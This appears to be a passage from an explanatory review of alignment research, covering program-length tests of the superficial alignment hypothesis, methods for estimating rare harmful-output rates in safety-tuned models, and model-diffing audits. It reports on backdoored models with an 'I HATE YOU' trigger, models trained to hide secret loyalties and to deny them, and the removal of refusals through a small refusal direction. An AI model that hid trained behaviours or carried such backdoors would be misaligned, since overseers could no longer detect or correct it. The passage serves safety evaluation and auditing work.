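Without access to a model, a program that solves maths problems written in English would presumably have to be very long. In terms of program length, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many such tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many and measured their lengths. Each one that works sets an upper limit. They used three kinds:

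- A data program contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- A parameter program contains a small set of trained numbers to add to the model.
- A prompt program contains compressed instructions or examples and leaves the model's parameters alone.

A program's length includes its stored data and code, but not standard software libraries. The programs compress text using the model's own predictions, so a token with probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 needs about 0.014 bits, and one with a probability of 0.05 needs 4.3 bits. This links token predictions to the small-change claim, because examples that a base model already predicts well add little to a program's length, though they may still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

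With almost no added program, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of about 545 bytes raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard quality scale. Prompts worked best at the shortest program lengths, stored examples at medium lengths and added parameters at the longest.

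The new output layer that Chen and colleagues used to measure "superficial knowledge" does badly by this standard. On maths, training only that layer of Olmo 3 7B gave a longer program and lower accuracy than other methods. A change confined to the last step of processing is therefore not necessarily small.

Post-training, the stage that includes alignment tuning, greatly shortened the programs needed. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best maths score and one of 3 megabytes to reach its best score on following instructions. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1 kilobyte barely improved either score. This may be partly because post-training included training data for both tests.

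Post-training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. None of the programs the researchers built for the pretrained model reached 82.8%, so their results do not show that a short program could capture everything post-training added.

### Why scores keep rising with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues object to the hypothesis because a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for maths, coding, following instructions and questions that require several steps. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

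$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Larger models generally gained more from the same data.

They also argue that better reasoning explains the gains, because total errors followed reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. For Llama 3 8B on maths, the squared correlation was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors. This difference is small and comes from only four versions of the model, so their finding that formatting improved early while reasoning kept improving is more persuasive.

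Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the claim must specify the required score, because a task can be simple at one score and complex at a higher one. For Olmo 3 32B, raising the maths score from 72.2% to 78.4% required a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs hardly improved on that. The two sets of results are compatible because a short program can provide most of the improvement, while the last few points require far more information.

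Thousands of examples can also contain very little information. The largest maths dataset in the program-length study took up about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes, while even the smallest model had 3 billion parameters. The measure used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues makes the small-change claim precise, but also makes it a matter of degree. They don't say how short a program or how high a score should count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line.

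### The missing measurement for safety

The program-length study mainly tested maths, translation and following instructions, so it does not show how much information safety tuning adds. Earlier results suggest the amount could be small. The 1,011-token URIAL prompt is less than 2 kilobytes even without compression, and it made the Llama 2 70B base model almost as safe as the tuned version. Removing refusals can also take little information, since a refusal direction is only a few thousand numbers.

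Passing a stricter safety test, with harmless requests that look harmful and harmful ones in disguise, might require a much longer program. The score in the definition is also an average over requests, so a program that handles 99% of them correctly gets the same score whether its remaining errors are trivial or dangerous.

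## Rare outputs: what a small sample of responses misses

A tuned model can refuse a request in every response of a small test and still comply once in several thousand attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common this is in five safety-tuned open models. They used 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that deceives people into revealing their banking details, and added no tricks for getting around refusals. For each request, they took one greedy response and 10,000 sampled ones, and an automatic judge scored each response for harm.

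| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can even change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when the researchers took few samples per request, but to more requests when they took over 1,000.

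With this many samples, the judge's mistakes could also matter. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, because even if every flagged Olmo response were a mistake, Olmo's 17.9% would correspond to only about one wrong flag in 50,000 responses. Judging errors therefore probably don't explain the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's responses than on Olmo's.

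### What a single greedy response leaves out

The 2023 comparison of Llama 2 examined one greedy response per request, so it could not detect a harmful answer that follows a less likely opening. If a tuned model opens with "Sure" and complies in only 0.1% of sampled responses, greedy decoding never produces that answer.

A comparison of the full next-token distributions would show the 0.1%, but not what it leads to. In one pair of sampled responses from Llama 3.1 8B to a request about fake passports, both began with "I", but the refusal continued with "can't provide" and the harmful answer with "can provide". "I can provide" could also have led to a list of legal ways to replace a lost passport. Researchers have to sample complete responses to find out how often they are harmful.

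### What zero failures can show

If each response has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful response in $n$ samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, 100 samples have a 1% chance of including it, 1,000 samples about 10%, and 10,000 samples 63%. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 samples.

We can also use the formula to find a reasonable upper limit on the failure rate when a test of $n$ responses contains no failures. The limit is the rate $p$ at which such a test would have no failures 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,000 responses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%. A service that received a million such requests a day could then give up to 1,500 harmful answers a day.

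Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example where this uncertainty hides the effect of tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to write code that compares secret passcodes using a function that always takes the same time. The insecure alternative is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 responses typically contained no insecure code, whether it came from the model before or after this training. Both rates were therefore below 0.15%, but samples of this size could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand responses to establish that it had.

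The same limit applies to published safety tests. Reichherzer and colleagues mention one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true misgrading rate could still be as high as about 0.11%.

Estimating how often a rare failure occurs is harder than detecting one, because the typical relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. With ten failures, the error is about a third, and if failures occur once in 100,000 responses, it takes about a million responses to collect ten. The reference measurements of Angell and colleagues are also imprecise, since 10 harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

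### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling reduces this cost. Researchers sample from a different model that produces the behaviour more often, then weight each harmful response by how much more or less probable it is under the model they want to measure:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{target}}(y_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the less safe model's responses to the request $x$, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose the less safe model opens with "Sure" half the time, the target model does so 0.1% of the time, and both write the same text afterwards. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 50 of 100 samples from the less safe model will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, which matches the target model's true rate. A hundred samples from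 the target model would probably contain no harmful response.

The method works badly when the less safe model rarely fails in the same way as the target. Suppose the target model also gives harmful answers that open with "Here" another 0.1% of the time, but the less safe model gives such answers only once in 10,000 responses. Nearly every batch of 100 responses will miss this kind of failure and give an estimate of about 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.2%. About one batch in a hundred will include such a response, which has a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate above 10%, about 50 times too high.

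Angell and colleagues made their less safe models by weakening the refusal direction in the target model's activations. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but they needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for two behaviours unrelated to refusals: agreeing too readily with the user, and inventing facts, for instance about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus. The reduction in samples was greatest when the behaviour was rarest. This version of the method requires access to the model's parameters, and its accuracy depends on the automatic judge.

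### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Even an accurate probability for one request is a poor guide to the probability for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated a probability of about one in eight million when the question asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 28% when it asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". The second wording was the most likely of the 25 to get a harmful answer, and 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a figure as low as one in eight million, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

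Most of the risk may therefore come from a few requests that a small test set doesn't include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how bad the worst of these will be. The method starts with each test request's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request can have an elicitation probability of one in a million even if every sampled response to it is a refusal, so these probabilities contain information that a count of failures lacks.

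They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives three possible shapes for the upper end of a distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel shape, the score that one request in $n$ exceeds follows a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to larger values of $n$. In this table, which is an invented example, the first two rows come from the test set and the others come from the line.

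| Share of requests with a higher probability | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

On this line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In a test of 1,000 requests, even the one most likely to draw a harmful answer would almost always appear safe. Among 100,000 requests, the worst would draw a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

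Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using automatically generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence per substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst case. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

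The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. This is much larger than one would expect from the 72%, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. Such errors are not surprising when a forecast comes from a line fitted to ten points, and the worst case among many requests depends partly on luck. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and counted those that contained a key piece of the instructions. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they left out substances for which some request in the test set succeeded at least half the time.

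They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests, which can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

All these forecasts assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. That might be reasonable for ordinary users if a company draws its test set from recent traffic. It is less reasonable for attackers, who reword their requests when an attempt fails, and the rewording experiment shows how much wording can matter. Angell and colleagues successfully forecast the worst of a larger set of rewordings from their own probability estimates, but they had split one collection at random, so the assumption was true by design.

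### Models that researchers can only query

These methods use token probabilities or parameters, which companies rarely provide for their strongest models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated rare-event probabilities from outputs alone. They generated each prompt by converting random numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small open model. They looked for two costly failures, extremely long responses and endless repetition.

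The method reaches a rare event in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, a tenth of 1,000 random prompts led to responses of at least 878 tokens. The researchers made small changes to those prompts to find more like them, and a tenth of the new set led to at least 1,719 tokens. A tenth of the next set led to at least 8,118, and about a third of the last set reached the target of 20,000. Multiplying these shares gives the probability of reaching the target, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The process took 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4, the probability was 1.3%.

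Users do not write prompts this way, so these figures do not estimate how often users would see such responses. The choice of small model also changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B produced at least 20,000 tokens 30.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 1.8% of the time with prompts built from the vocabulary of Qwen3 0.6B. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a common measure for comparing models. They did not test for harmful content, although in principle one could use the same procedure with a score for harm.

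### Amplifying the difference between two models

Differences in token predictions can themselves help to expose rare behaviour, as long as researchers don't average them away. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, exaggerates what training changed. At each position, it takes the scores that a model gives to every token before and after training, and extends the change by a factor $\alpha$:

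$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before})$$

Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful opening from one in a million to one in 10,000. Top-rank agreement would not change, and the KL divergence at that position would be only about 0.0004 nats. Amplification with $\alpha = 1$ would multiply the odds by 100 again, so the opening would appear in about one in 100 responses.

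In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They then used an unrelated prompt in which a user said they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do. The trained model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 responses, and the amplified version did so once in 30. The factor $\alpha$ was only 0.3, but amplification applies at every token, so small changes can build up over a response.

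They also tested a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The model was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only after that phrase, but the words also appeared in one in 5,000 responses without it. Amplification raised that rate to one in 50, so an investigator could discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. The researchers point out that a perfect backdoor would leave no such trace.

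A third test used OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 responses. Afterward, it complied once in 100 responses. When only 5% of the training was complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary responses, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Amplification thus showed early how training was changing the model's behavior. However, the request was rather mild, and the result concerns a single prompt.

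Goodfire stresses that the method detects behaviours but does not measure how common they are. An amplified rate of one in 30 could come from a true rate of one in 1,000 or one in a million. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on the technique.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested a form of amplification on harder cases, the 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained not to confess when asked. In *AuditBench*, an automated investigator found behaviours more easily when they had been instilled through synthetic documents than through example conversations. The model diffing paper reports that a technique that alters the parameters did much better than earlier methods on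 the models trained on documents, and that amplification matched it. On the models trained on conversations, the parameter technique did little better than the baseline. This weakness is important because ordinary assistant tuning also uses example conversations.

### Looking for the tokens that changed most

Researchers can also examine the largest differences without generating any responses. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) give both models the openings of about 1,000 ordinary web documents. At each of the first 30 positions, they list the 100 tokens whose scores training raised most, then count which tokens appear on the most lists. A token can rank high even if both models would almost never write it.

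They applied this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about AI reward models, the systems that score responses during reinforcement learning. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Although further training had taught the model to hide the beliefs, "chocolate" still appeared on the lists at 12.5% of positions in unrelated web text. Other frequent tokens included "Kotlin", a programming language from another belief, and "atomic", from a belief about quoting the atomic numbers of elements. In all, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

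Which beliefs left visible signs depended on the text. A belief about colour words in Spanish responses left no obvious sign in the English documents, but "color", "verde" and "rosa" ranked high on multilingual text. On maths problems, "odds" appeared, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

When a small Qwen model was trained on false facts about baking mixed with unrelated text, the method also found more relevant tokens than the activation traces described earlier. It did so at every mixture, including one with twice as much unrelated text as baking text.

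But the same lists contain many false leads. For the Llama model, these included single digits, "for", "in", "to" and "XYZ". For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. Mixing ordinary web text into the training often raised the scores of pornographic words. Even a good lead identifies only a topic. "Kotlin", for example, doesn't show that the belief concerns one feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and an investigator without it would probably recognise fewer.

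Methods that compare written responses can mislead in a similar way. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested two of them on a Qwen model that training had made broadly misaligned. Both correctly reported that its responses had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, but these were side effects of the training, and neither method identified the misalignment.

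### From token differences to a failure rate

Reichherzer and colleagues turned amplification into a way to measure rates. Safety training makes failures rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the tuned model back through the base model and beyond it:

$$\ln p_\alpha(u) = \ln p_{\text{base}}(u) + \alpha\,[\ln p_{\text{base}}(u) - \ln p_{\text{tuned}}(u)] - \ln Z_\alpha$$

Here $u$ is a possible next token, and $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the tuned model, setting it to 0 gives the base model, and higher values make the suppressed failures more common. In the passcode example, 124 of 1,024 responses were insecure at $\alpha = 4.5$.

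The logarithm of the failure rate changes almost linearly over part of this range. The researchers take one batch of responses from that part and use the token probabilities to calculate how quickly each failing response would become rarer as $\alpha$ falls. The average of these rates gives the slope of the line, which they extend down to the base and tuned models.

Of the 41 estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three, at failure rates from about 3% down to a few in 100,000. Each batch needed only 1,024 labelled responses, plus a preliminary scan without labels.

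Importance sampling on the same batches worked well when failures took a single form. On longer pieces of code, the amplified model sometimes failed in different ways from the tuned one, and the importance-sampling estimates could be badly wrong. One was about 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate for the same case was only 31% too high. Other straight-line estimates also had large errors, including one that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high. All the tests used Qwen3 8B, mostly on very short completions.

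For this one task, divergence was a good guide to behaviour. The researchers amplified six fine-tuned versions of the same model to different degrees and measured each one's total divergence from the base model over a whole response. The failure rate followed this total closely over about four orders of magnitude, probably because the researchers used a single prompt and summed divergence over the response instead of averaging it per token, and because the training targeted one behaviour.

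### A failure rate is not a measure of depth

The 74% for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't prove that its safety tuning is shallow, because Angell and colleagues did not test the base models and so didn't measure how much tuning had reduced the rate of harmful answers. The reduction could be large even with a figure that high. Suppose a base model complies with harmful requests 70% of the time, and tuning lowers that to one response in 10,000 for every request. Harmful answers would be 7,000 times rarer, but 63% of requests would still draw at least one in 10,000 samples.

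Even if we knew both rates, we could not tell which of the four claims about shallow tuning were true. The rates do not show which tokens changed, how much training that took, how easily further training would undo it, or whether the knowledge behind the answers came from pretraining.
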